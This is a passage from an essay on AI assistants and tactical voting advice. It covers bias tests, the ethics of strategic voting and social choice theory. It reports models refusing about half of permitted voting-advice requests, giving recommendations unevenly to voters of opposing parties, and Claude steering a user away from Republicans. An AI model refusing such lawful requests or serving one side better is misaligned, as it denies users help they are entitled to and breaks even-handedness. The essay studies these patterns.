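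This reply justifies stating the premises but not leaving out the candidate's name. An assistant could say "Rank M first, because this poll has R losing to L and M beating L," and a voter could check that as easily as the conditional.

### A test of even-handedness

An assistant should give all sides the same level of help, whatever level its company allows. One test would be to ask it the same tactical question while posing as supporters of opposing candidates, then compare how useful the answers are.

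Equally useful answers can differ. In the election with one hundred voters, R's supporters have a reason to compromise, while L's supporters should vote sincerely unless they expect R's supporters to compromise. An assistant that correctly gave the two groups different advice might look biased, so the test needs a mirrored election, in which L and R swap places in every voter's ranking. R now leads with 40 first choices to L's 35, and L's supporters should consider ranking M first. They should get the same quality of help that R's supporters got before. Testers could then attach real party names to L and R and see whether the answers changed.

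No published study appears to have done this with tactical questions. The closest method from an AI company is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Using a Claude model to grade Claude is a concern, but GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

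These scores provide little evidence about voting advice. The 2025 test mostly covered American political issues and assessed each answer separately, so it would not detect an assistant that advised one side's voters after they rephrased a question once but the other side's only after three rephrasings.

The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* is closer to the subject. It describes a test in which six invented voters, three leaning Democratic and three Republican, asked twelve models which party to vote for. The models had to answer "Democrat" or "Republican", or say that they could not assist. They refused 51.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, refused 65% here. The two tests differ a good deal, but a model's willingness to discuss politics is clearly a poor guide to whether it will give voting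 advice.

Across all twelve models, Democratic-leaning voters got a recommendation in 361 of 720 attempts and Republican-leaning voters in 339. The overall difference is small because larger differences in individual models partly cancel out. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Recommendations to Democratic-leaning voters (of 60) | Recommendations to Republican-leaning voters (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
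| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 38 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 50 |

The 60 attempts on each side were six prompts repeated ten times, with settings that kept the answers from varying much, so Gemini 3 Flash's ten recommendations could all have come from one prompt. Even so, the results show why testers should report each model separately.

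Whenever these models made a recommendation, they named the party that matched the voter, so the only unevenness was in who got an answer. In Hungary, the accuracy of the answers was uneven. Simon reports that ChatGPT and Gemini usually recognised voters whose views matched Fidesz, but often misclassified those who matched its rival Tisza or directed them to other parties. A test of tactical voting advice would have to score who gets an answer, whether it is accurate, and how many times each voter had to ask.

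Such a test could be run on a large scale. During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are now studying what chatbots tell voters about political races. They told Hsu that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

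## The view that assistants should give tactical advice to voters who ask

People who favor open tactical advice think the assistant should end its answer to the supporter of R by telling her to rank M first and explaining why.

Supporters argue that strategic voting is lawful and common, and that an adviser should serve the goals of the person who asks. They add that some voters are better at tactics than others, and that advice open to everyone could narrow this gap, while refusal leaves it in place. Critics reply that strategic voting is wrong even though it is lawful and common.

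### A common practice

Under a secret ballot, nobody can make voters support their favourite, and many choose not to. *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections* (2022) reports that nearly one in three British voters choose a "lesser evil", and cites estimates of up to 30% for France's 2002 presidential election and Slovenia's 2011 parliamentary election.

The British figure of one in three is probably too high as a share of all voters. In *Who votes more strategically?* (2019), Eggers and Vivyan studied 24,923 respondents to the British Election Study, an academic survey, from the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They estimated that 8,066 people, about a third, would have improved their expected result by deserting their favourite party. Of these, 3,124 cast the most useful strategic vote. Another 586 people deserted their favourite when they would have done better to stay,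 and the two groups together make up 15% of the sample. One in three is closer to the share who desert a party when it has no chance locally.

On these figures, nearly 5,000 people did not cast a strategic vote that would have helped them. Some had good reasons, but others might have wanted advice, and the 586 might have too.

### Serving the voter's goals

Supporters of tactical advice think an assistant should act like an accountant who tells clients about lawful deductions regardless of her own opinion of the tax code. The assistant would take the voter's order of preference and work out which ballot serves it best.

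But a voter's goals can be bad. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *When Encouraging Bad Voters to Vote Badly is the Right Thing to Do* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016) that people who choose to vote owe their fellow citizens a duty of care, and should vote for what they have good reason to think are the right ends of government, "consistent with strategic voting". If Brennan is right, an assistant may sometimes have reason not to help. That reason would apply equally to helping someone vote sincerely for a terrible candidate, so it isn't an objection to tactical advice in particular.

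### Is a strategic ballot a lie?

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system for ranked ballots. When critics pointed out that voters could exploit it, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men". *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) uses his remark to introduce the "sincerity argument", which holds that strategic voters are dishonest because they submit preferences that are not their real ones.

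A mark beside a candidate's name is more like a move in a procedure, such as a bid at an auction, than an assertion. The argument that tactical voting is lying treats it as an assertion. People lie when they assert something they believe to be false, usually so that somebody else will believe it, as when they write a false address on a registration form. A bidder who offers less than the most they would pay for a painting has not lied about what it is worth to them.

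A ranked ballot looks more like an assertion, because voters are usually instructed to rank candidates in order of preference. But the officials who count it do not check whether the ranking matches the voter's real preferences, and under a secret ballot they could not find out.

Dowding and van Hees reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who buys beer because they can't afford champagne is not pretending to prefer beer. Similarly, supporters of Ralph Nader, a minor candidate in the 2000 US presidential election, could vote for Al Gore because Nader could not win and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this "sincere manipulation". The vote is strategic, but the voter casts it to help elect Gore.

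They contrast this with voting for one candidate in order to elect another, which they call insincere manipulation. They prove that insincere manipulation is never needed under some rules, because any group that could gain by misreporting its preferences could also gain by sincere manipulation. A rule has this property exactly when it meets a condition they call top-monotonicity. Under a top-monotonic rule, a winning candidate must still win if some voters move that candidate to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the other names. Plurality meets this condition because the change can only add to the winner's votes and take votes from rivals.

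Ranked-choice voting fails the test. Suppose 45 voters rank L first, 28 rank M first and 27 rank R first. R's supporters all put M second, and M's supporters split evenly between L and R. If everyone votes sincerely, R drops out and M beats L by 55 to 45. If two of L's supporters rank R first instead, the first count becomes L 43, R 29 and M 28, so M drops out and L beats R by 57 to 43. If those two voters then moved L, now the winner, back to the top of their ballots, L would lose.

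The beer-and-champagne defence therefore covers a compromise vote but not this push-over vote, in which two people vote for their last choice to defeat it. The push-over vote still isn't a lie if a ballot is a move rather than a statement. Anyone who finds it distasteful has to object on other grounds, perhaps that it makes the count a misleading record of support.

Strategic voters can tell lies outside the polling booth. Dowding and van Hees imagine Bush supporters who falsely assert that they support Gore, so that Nader's supporters think Gore is safe and stay with Nader. An assistant could consistently help a voter with a tactical ballot and refuse to help the same voter deceive a pollster.

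*Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections* separates a weak defence from a strong one. On the weak defence, strategic voting is acceptable because it can be sincere in Dowding and van Hees's sense. On the strong defence, voting is an ethics-free device for making decisions, so no way of filling in a ballot is morally wrong. The strong defence goes too far, because a ballot can be careless or cruel even if it is a move rather than an assertion. The same article calls voting "a morally charged activity", because voters choose for children, non-voters and people abroad as well as themselves.

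### Does strategy hide what voters want?

The political scientist William Riker argued that because every reasonable voting rule is manipulable, nobody can rule out that strategy produced a given result. He concluded that no result can be said to express the will of the people.

However, strategic voting can bring a result closer to what voters want. In the earlier example, the six compromise votes changed the winner from L to M, whom most voters preferred to L. They also made the first count understate R's support, a real drawback that has to be weighed against the election of a better-liked winner.

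Mark Satterthwaite, an economist who helped to prove that manipulation is unavoidable, gave five objections to it in his 1973 doctoral thesis. Dowding and van Hees answer each one:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Skilled voters gain an advantage over unskilled ones. | The fault lies in unequal information, and voters ought to understand the rule and each other. |
| Voters waste effort finding out what others want. | Finding out what others want is part of politics and leads people to compromise and form alliances. |
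| Voters have a reason to hide their preferences. | They can have one in a two-candidate race too, where no strategic vote is possible. |
| Representatives' voting records become harder to read. | Constituents mainly need to know how their representatives voted. |
| Results depend on guesses about other voters, and so partly on chance. | The uncertainty gives people more reason to learn about the electorate. |

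The objection about representatives concerns open votes in parliaments and has little to do with a citizen's secret ballot. The reply about hidden preferences seems right. If Gore leads narrowly in a two-way race, Bush's supporters can still pretend that Gore is safe so that his voters stay at home.

The reply on chance is weaker. Voters who have a reason to learn about the electorate may still get it wrong, and a voter who trusts a bad poll may desert a candidate who could have won. Dowding and van Hees themselves call this perhaps the strongest of the transparency objections, and they accept that manipulation could do very serious harm in some elections.

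AI assistants also weaken their other replies. They welcome strategic voting because it gives people a reason to study the rule, work out their full order of preference and find out what their neighbours think. A voter who can ask an assistant has much less reason to do any of this. If the assistant answers only "Rank M first", the voter gets the tactical benefit without the education that was supposed to justify it. Their article therefore gives more support to an assistant that explains its recommendation than to one that only gives it.

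Some critics also say that strategic voting breaks the principle of equal votes, because Nader's supporters had a useful second option and supporters of Bush and Gore did not. Dowding and van Hees answer that the principle gives each person one vote to use as they like, which need not go to their favourite. This seems right about the principle, but it leaves open whether some groups use their vote more effectively than others.

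### Which British voters vote more strategically

To answer that question, Eggers and Vivyan first needed to know who would gain from a strategic vote. Respondents had rated each party from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated the ratings as a measure of how much each person wanted each party to win locally. They then used a statistical model centred on the actual result to estimate how likely any two parties were to tie for first place in the constituency.

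From these they calculated a voter's tactical incentive, τ (the Greek letter tau):

τ = p(j)·u − p(1)·u

Here u lists the voter's ratings of the parties, p(1) lists each party's chance of winning if the voter supports their favourite, and p(j) lists those chances if the voter casts the most useful strategic vote instead. Each product is the voter's expected rating of the winner. If τ is positive, the strategic vote gives the voter a better expected result than voting for their favourite.

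A group's "strategic responsiveness" is the share who cast the strategic vote when it helped, minus the share who cast it when it didn't. For the whole sample, it was 38.7% minus 3.5%, or about 35 percentage points. The measure doesn't depend on how people reached their decision, so a voter who followed an assistant's advice would count the same as one who followed a friend's instructions or studied the polls.

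| Group | Voted strategically when it helped | Strategic responsiveness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 28 |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 36 |
| 60 and over | 41% | 38 |
| Lowest income third | 37% | 33 |
| Middle income third | 37% | 34 |
| Highest income third | 43% | 40 |
| GCSE level or below | 38% | 35 |
| A-level | 37% | 33 |
| Degree | 41% | 37 |

Older voters were clearly more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, although the income gap varied between elections. Education made little difference, which is surprising if tactical voting depends mainly on reasoning. Women were slightly more strategic than men, and people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives were slightly more strategic than those with the opposite preference.

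Groups differ much less in how well they vote tactically than in turnout. Eggers and Vivyan estimate that bad tactical choices wasted about 3.3 more votes per hundred among the young than among the old, while the gap in turnout was about 34 points. Between poor and rich voters, the gaps were 2.3 votes per hundred and 14 points. An assistant that persuaded young people to vote would do far more for equality than one that improved their tactics. But the groups that vote less often also use their votes less effectively.

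Whether advice would close the age and income gaps in strategic voting depends on what causes them. People who correctly predicted the local winner were more strategic, but both gaps remained after Eggers and Vivyan controlled for this and other signs of political information. The age gap shrank substantially when they controlled for attitudes, such as the belief that people should vote for their favorite party even if it is unlikely to win. Some young voters apparently understood the tactical option and did not want it. The income gap remained unexplained.

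This counts against the equality argument but doesn't refute it. Predicting the local winner is different from being told which vote would help, and nobody has tested whether such advice narrows the gap. Younger people, one of the less strategic groups, are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so the advice would at least reach them.

Eggers and Vivyan reply to Dowding and van Hees. They agree that it is good for voters to learn about one another, but think this must be weighed against the under-representation of people with less time and money to study polls. They conclude that their findings strengthen the case for electoral systems that reward strategy less often.

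### Boston's school places

The clearest example of officials changing a rule for this reason comes from school admissions. Until 2005, families in Boston ranked the public schools they wanted, and each school first gave its places to children who had ranked it first. If it had too few places for them, it used priorities such as having a sibling there or living nearby, and then a lottery. It considered second choices only if places remained.

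Under this rule, a family could lose out by ranking schools honestly. Suppose a child has top priority at school B but prefers the more popular school A. The family truthfully ranks A first and B second. A turns the child down, and by then B has filled up with children who ranked it first, including some with lower priority. The child would have got into B if the family had ranked it first.

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) looked for families who listed an overdemanded school second, a mistake they could identify without knowing what the families really wanted. A school was overdemanded if more families ranked it first than it had places, so listing it second was pointless because it would always fill up before second choices were considered. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) listed overdemanded schools both first and second, and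 782 of those got none of the schools on their list. Sixty-three of the 782 would have got one if they had left out the second school.

Sixty-three is a small number, but it covers only the harm from one kind of mistake. Meanwhile, an organised group of parents in the city's West Zone had worked out how to avoid that mistake and discussed tactics at its meetings.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled a city in which some families report their true school preferences and others submit the list that serves them best, given what everyone else does. They found that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones. At the best equilibrium for the strategic families, each of them does at least as well as it would under Boston's replacement rule, which gives no family a reason to misreport.

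Later work qualifies this result. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) show in *Playing on a Level Field* that when schools put many children in the same priority class, many honest students can prefer the old rule and many strategic students can prefer the new one. Akbarpour, Kapor and Neilson (2022) find that rules of the old kind favour students with an outside option, such as a place at a private school. That option lets them gamble on a popular school, and good advice would not give other families the same safety.

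The comparison with a school system is weaker because tactical voters also help others who share their preferences. A strategic family that gets a school place takes it from another family, but when six of R's supporters elect M, the 29 who stayed with R benefit just as much. A voter who is bad at tactics loses nothing if enough people with the same preferences are good at them. Unequal skill matters in elections when one side's voters use their ballots better than the other's. Differences in skill by age and income are therefore worrying, since old and young, and rich and poor, tend to want different things from government.

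### Change the rule or advise everyone

Boston changed its school-assignment rule. According to Pathak and Sönmez, the leader of the West Zone parents' group had asked the city to keep the old rule and instead give parents more resources to make an informed choice. The group already knew how to rank schools strategically, so it stood to lose its advantage under a rule that made this skill useless.

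The city had been offering some tactical advice to everyone. Its official school guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools", and family resource centres could tell them which schools those were. Nearly a fifth of students still made the avoidable mistake. Public advice helps only people who find it, understand it and apply it to their own case.

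An AI assistant could do better than a printed guide because it can apply the advice to one person's list or ballot. Even so, Pathak and Sönmez's model gives a reason to prefer changing the rule where possible. In that model, if advice had made every Boston family strategic under the old rule, all of them would have put effort into strategy and none would have done better than under the new rule.

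Electoral reformers can't remove the incentive for strategy as Boston did, because every reasonable voting rule is manipulable. A new rule can make strategy rarer or harder, which would help, but it takes years to adopt. Advice can help someone who has a ballot to return this week. It may also help that voter's opponents, and supporters of open advice should accept this, because the equality argument fails if only one side gets good answers.

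### Ten races in California

Scott Alexander tried out such an adviser before California's June 2026 primary. In *Use AI This Election*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says he told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housebuilding, and named three political writers he liked. He asked for each candidate's record, policies and endorsements, the main differences between the candidates, and advice.

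Alexander did not ask who could win, but Claude raised it. In the race for state schools superintendent, it recommended Al Muratsuchi, mainly for his work on reading lessons, and added that he was fairly likely to reach the November runoff. It explained that "a vote for the second-best candidate who finishes fourth doesn't accomplish anything". It said that Gus Mattammal, whose views on school choice were closer to those of one of Alexander's favourite writers, was significantly less viable.

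The tactical reasoning was incomplete. A vote for a candidate who is certain to reach the runoff changes the result no more than a vote for one who finishes fourth. A tactical vote matters only if the candidate is near the line between second and third place, and the answer Alexander published cites no poll on this. Alexander voted for another candidate, Josh Newman, with Muratsuchi a close second.

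He graded Claude on ten races in which he had been undecided. An A meant it had picked the candidate he eventually voted for, a B his second choice in a large field, and a C someone he disagreed with but could understand. An F would have meant someone he hated. Claude got five As, three Bs and two Cs.

The grades are encouraging, but they come from a single voter, who says he used no strict controls. They measure agreement with votes he cast after reading Claude's advice, so Claude may have received some of the As because it persuaded him. They are also weak evidence about tactical advice, since Claude mostly matched him to candidates.

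Claude missed some of Alexander's preferences. He likes to make his vote count in important races, but makes "fun/utopian/conscience-guided choices" in races that don't matter. He had not told Claude this, and it tended to ignore fringe candidates with no chance. It also treated him almost as a single-issue voter on housing and steered him away from Republicans more than he wanted. When he finally asked it to forget his beliefs and recommend whomever it liked, it changed four of its picks, and he preferred three of the new ones to the old ones.

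Alexander would still trust Claude over a newspaper endorsement if he had no time for research, and much of his hope for a good future with advanced AI rests on people using such advisers to make better political decisions. But his test shows that serving a voter's goals can be difficult, because a short description of someone's politics can leave out what they want their vote to do.

### Affecting the result and expressing a view

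Political scientists distinguish instrumental voting, which aims at a result, from expressive voting, which people value for what it says or means to them. Eggers and Vivyan put both into one simple condition. A voter deserts their favourite when

τ > b + ε

where τ is the real tactical gain, b is the value the voter places on supporting their favourite, and ε (epsilon) is the voter's error in judging the gain. An assistant with good information can reduce ε. It has no way to calculate b, because b depends on what the voter cares about.

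For most people τ is tiny. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, Eggers and Vivyan put the chance of a tie between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats at about 8 in 100,000. If a Green supporter also gave the Liberal Democrats 10 out of 10 and gave the Conservatives 0, switching to the Liberal Democrats would have raised the expected rating of the winner by about 10 × 0.00008, or 0.0008 of a point. That was roughly the largest gain for anyone in the sample. The stakes look bigger to a voter who also counts the effect on everyone else in the constituency, but someone who enjoys voting Green even slightly could reasonably ignore the tactical gain.

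Dowding and van Hees point out that a compromise vote can also be expressive, because the voter does hope that candidate will win. A push-over vote is much less expressive.

Other voters want to influence a later election. They may back a small party now so that it looks viable in four years, or to warn a large party not to take them for granted. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2019) objects to calling such votes "wasted", because the voters may be trying to address the long-term problem of an unresponsive political class. Eggers and Vivyan suspect that some younger voters think this way. If so, an assistant that helped them gain influence over the current election would reduce their influence over later ones.

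Even a voter who is sure they want to affect today's result may find the compromise painful. In Universiteit Leiden's *Still unsure who to vote for?* (2025), the political theorist Andrei Poama summarises an article written with Elise Roumeas that defines a strategic vote partly by what the voter gives up. They argue that a strategic voter sacrifices a conviction and usually feels regret, disappointment or even shame. A left-wing Dutch voter who moves between two similar parties because one is ahead in the polls is, on their account, merely undecided. They suggest that voters imagine choosing the party with the better chances and notice how they feel.

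This definition is too narrow, because a voter can abandon a favourite candidate for tactical reasons and feel nothing. It is still a useful question for an assistant to ask, because the answer gives some idea of how large b is.

Voters on one side may also have to compromise their convictions more than their opponents do, by backing a lesser evil to protect democracy. Mráz (2025), in *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism*, treats this as a problem of political equality. An assistant can tell those voters which compromise would work, but its advice can't make the compromise a smaller sacrifice.

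An assistant that gives tactical advice has to ask what the voter wants the vote to do before it names a candidate. It could ask Alexander whether he wants to influence who wins this race or to support the candidate he admires most, and whether his answer changes when the race is unimportant or one-sided. If he wants to influence the result, the advice should cover each candidate's chances of winning and the evidence for them. If he wants to express a view, the assistant should include fringe candidates too.

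## What social choice theory proves about strategic voting

Social choice theorists, who study ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision, proved in the 1970s that no acceptable voting rule for three or more candidates guarantees that a sincere ballot is always a voter's best one. If such a rule existed, an assistant could tell everyone to vote honestly without looking at polls. Because none does, a voter who has told an assistant what they want their vote to do still needs a forecast before they can vote tactically. Theorists have since looked for ways around the result, and for rules that at least make strategy harder.

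### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently and in different ways. Gibbard (1977) states it exactly in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. If a rule picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, or one voter is a dictator, or no more than two candidates can ever win.

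In symbols, let f be the rule and let P₁, …, Pₙ be the voters' true rankings. If at least three candidates can win and there is no dictator, then for some set of true rankings there is a voter i and a false ranking Q such that voter i prefers

f(P₁, …, Q, …, Pₙ) to f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ)

where Q replaces Pᵢ and nobody else changes their ballot.

The three-candidate condition applies to the number of candidates who can win, not the number on the ballot. With two possible winners, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate.

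A dictator is a voter whose first choice wins however anyone else votes. Dictatorship is also strategy-proof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot affects the result.

The theorem also requires the ballots to determine a single winner. If a rule can produce ties but breaks them by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, the theorem applies to the rule and tie-break together. For rules that can declare several joint winners, *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) cites a similar result, the Duggan–Schwartz theorem, which covers voters who judge a set of joint winners by its best or worst member.

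Finally, voters may hold any order of preference. This condition is easy to overlook, and dropping it opens one of the few real escapes.

Approval voting, in which voters tick as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most ticks wins, does not use rankings, but a more general theorem covers it. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) considered any procedure in which the actions people choose determine an outcome. He proved that only trivial procedures guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, which is an action at least as good as any other whatever the rest do. This version probably matters more to anyone who advises voters. Without a dominant strategy, the best ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote, whatever the ballot format.

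### Why the theorem holds

Endriss (2024) proves the theorem in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* using a property called strong monotonicity. Under a strongly monotonic rule, a winning candidate x still wins if some voters change their ballots without moving any candidate from below x to above x.

Every strategy-proof rule must have this property, because a rule without it gives some voter a reason to misreport their ranking. Suppose one voter changes from ranking P to ranking P′ in the permitted way, and the winner changes from x to y. If y is above x in P, a voter whose true ranking is P can gain by submitting P′. If x is above y in P, then x is also above y in P′, so a voter whose true ranking is P′ can gain by submitting P, which elects x.

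Ranked-choice voting fails this test in the earlier election with one hundred voters. When six of R's supporters moved M to the top, L stayed last on their ballots, so no candidate moved from below L to above L, yet L lost. If the six change their ballots one at a time, one of those changes changes the winner, and the voter who made it prefers the new result.

The other half of the proof, a theorem by Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite, shows that a strongly monotonic rule with three or more possible winners must have a dictator. In outline, the argument starts with every voter ranking a first and b last, so a wins. The voters then move b to the top of their ballots one at a time. By the end b wins, and strong monotonicity rules out any winner other than a or b along the way, so the result must flip from a to b when one particular voter's ballot changes.

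Majority voting between two candidates also has a voter like this, but that voter decides the result only when the others are evenly split. With a third candidate, we can rearrange the other ballots around that candidate and apply strong monotonicity at each step to show that this voter can elect candidate a by ranking a first, even when everyone else ranks a last. The same argument shows that every candidate has a voter with this power. It must be the same voter each time, because two different voters could rank different candidates first, and both candidates can't win.

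### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that a chance to manipulate exists in at least one possible election. A rule counts as manipulable whether it gives one voter that chance in one election out of a billion or in every election.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe a later result by Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz that limits how rare opportunities for manipulation can be when ballots are drawn completely at random. Unless a rule is very close to one of the unacceptable strategy-proof rules, the chance that somebody can manipulate the election may shrink as voters and candidates are added, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of their numbers. Real ballots are far from random, so the result is little help in estimating how often actual elections can be manipulated, which requires data on those elections.

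The theorem also assumes that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. Most voters don't, and they may not spot an opportunity even when they have one.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when several people vote strategically at once. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, give an example with four voters under plurality, where ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Two voters like c best. The third prefers a to b and the fourth b to a, and both rank c last. If everyone votes sincerely, c wins with two votes. If only the third voter switches to b, b ties with c and wins. If only the fourth switches to a, a wins the same way. If both switch, c wins again. Each would rather the other switched, since that could elect their own favorite. Slinko and White also prove that every rule covered by the theorem sometimes gives a voter a safe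 strategic vote, though it is safe only if voters with other preferences stay sincere.

Strategic voting can elect a better-liked candidate, as it did with R's six compromisers. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that under plurality, a widely liked candidate can lose because everyone expects that candidate to lose. Voters may abandon even a candidate they know is popular if they doubt that other voters know it.

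### Leaving the result partly to chance

Gibbard showed in a 1977 article that a lottery can help, though with a drawback. One strategy-proof method is to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, so you have no reason to put anyone but your true favourite first.

Another method is to draw two candidates at random and elect the one whom a majority of voters rank above the other. A false ranking makes a difference only if the voter has reversed the two candidates drawn, and then it helps the one the voter likes less.

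Here is what the two methods would do with the electorate of one hundred, whose head-to-head results are M over L, M over R and L over R:

| Method | Chance that L wins | Chance that M wins | Chance that R wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Draw two candidates | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Toss a coin to choose the method | 37% | 46% | 18% |

None of the hundred voters could gain by lying about their preferences under any of these methods. But drawing one ballot at random would elect R about a third of the time, even though 65 of the hundred voters prefer M. A fringe candidate with 1% of first choices would have a 1% chance of winning.

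Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule that mixes ranked ballots with chance is a lottery over two kinds of rule, those that depend on only one voter's ballot and those that allow only two candidates to win. If there are three or more candidates and the rule must never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival, the lottery must pick one voter as dictator, whose first choice wins. Gibbard called his own examples "unattractive", and it is hard to imagine the losing side in a governor's race accepting a result chosen this way.

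Holliday and Pacuit study a different kind of uncertainty, in which voters don't know which of several methods will be used to count their ballots. They find situations where this uncertainty reduces or removes the incentive to misreport preferences. They think the chair of a hiring committee could plausibly fix the method before seeing the votes and not tell the voters which it is, but that this is perhaps implausible in a democratic political election, where voters would reasonably want to know the rules.

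### Candidates on a line

The more attractive way to avoid this result is to drop the assumption that voters may rank the candidates in any order. Suppose the candidates are arranged on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Under the median rule, each voter names their favourite, the answers are lined up from left to right, and the middle one wins.

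Suppose five candidates are ordered A, B, C, D, E from left to right, and five voters' favourites are A, A, B, D and E. The middle answer, B, wins. The voter who likes D best would prefer a winner further right, but naming E leaves B in the middle. She can change the result only by naming A, which makes A win, and she likes A even less than B. The two voters who favour A can't gain either, because a lie from one of them can only move the result to the right. Nobody can gain by lying, and with an odd number of voters the middle answer is always the Condorcet winner.

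The electorate of one hundred also has single-peaked preferences, with M between L and R. Counting from the left, L's 40 supporters come before M's 25, so the 50th and 51st voters both favour M. The median rule would elect M without anyone having to compromise. With the same voters, ranked-choice voting elected L and gave R's supporters a reason to vote insincerely. Single-peaked preferences therefore make voting strategy-proof only if the voting rule makes use of them.

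The median rule has the same problem in public elections. Someone would have to order the candidates along a line before the vote, and the candidates would have strong reasons to fight over their places. Many voters also care about more than one issue, or dislike the moderate candidate most. Conitzer and Walsh note that officials could reject any ranking that doesn't fit the line, but this would force those voters to misreport their preferences.

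### When the calculation is too hard

In the late 1980s, computer scientists proposed a different defence, arguing that even if a rule can be manipulated in principle, it might be safe in practice if nobody could work out how to do it.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, began by showing that many familiar rules lack this protection. They describe a simple procedure for a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a particular candidate to win. The voter puts that candidate first, then fills each place below with a candidate who can go there without overtaking the chosen one, and gives up if there is nobody. The procedure either finds a ballot that works or proves that none exists under plurality, the Borda count and several other rules.

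Borda intended his points system, the Borda count, for honest men. With three candidates, a first place earns two points and a second place one. In an example from Slinko and White, two voters rank a, b, c, a third ranks b, c, a, and a fourth ranks c, b, a. Ties are broken alphabetically. If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 5 points, to 4 for a and 3 for c.

One of the first two voters uses the procedure to elect a. She ranks a first. If she ranked b second, b would still win with 5 points, so she ranks c second instead. All three candidates then have 4 points, and a wins the tie. Her final ballot is a, c, b. This tactic of ranking a strong rival below a candidate the voter likes less is called burying. If both of the first two voters did it, c would win, which neither of them wants.

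The procedure requires judging each candidate's score without knowing how the lower places on the ballot will be filled. Ranked-choice voting doesn't meet this condition, because a change low on the ballot can alter who is eliminated next, and therefore which votes transfer to whom. In 1991, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulating the single transferable vote is NP-hard, even when it fills only one seat, which makes it the same as ranked-choice voting. This means no known method solves every case of the problem in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows.

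### Why hardness gives little protection

A result about the worst case may not hold in ordinary cases. It also matters little when there are few candidates, because a computer can try every possible ballot. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways and five in 120. A New York City voter who can rank up to five of eleven candidates has 64,471 possible ballots, which a computer can check quickly. Conitzer and Walsh note more generally that, with a fixed number of candidates and equally weighted votes, the computing time grows only moderately with the number of voters. When some votes weigh more than others, as in shareholder meetings, an election can be hard for a group to manipulate even with three or four candidates.

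The hard cases are rare, even with many candidates. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, wrote a program that either finds a winning manipulation for one voter or proves that there isn't one. He ran it on random ballots, on ballots that resembled one another, and on samples from two real sets of rankings. One set came from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and the other came from a university hiring committee.

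Almost all of the millions of elections Walsh tried were computationally easy. With 32 voters and 32 candidates, the program took an average of 0.09 seconds on a Pentium 4 desktop. With 128 of each, it took just under three minutes, compared with nearly two hours for an older method. The best known upper bound on the older method's work grows by a factor of 1.62 with each extra candidate, and exceeds 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. On random ballots with a fixed number of voters, Walsh measured a factor of about 1.008.

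The calculation became slow only when there were many voters and many candidates, and in those elections one voter could hardly ever change the result. An earlier version, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), conjectures that the problem may be easy for any election with up to a hundred voters and candidates, and people are unlikely to rank more candidates than that.

Designers can make the calculation harder, such as by adding a preliminary round that pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each pair. But most such proposals also rest on worst-case proofs, so the same objection applies.

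### What cheap computation changes

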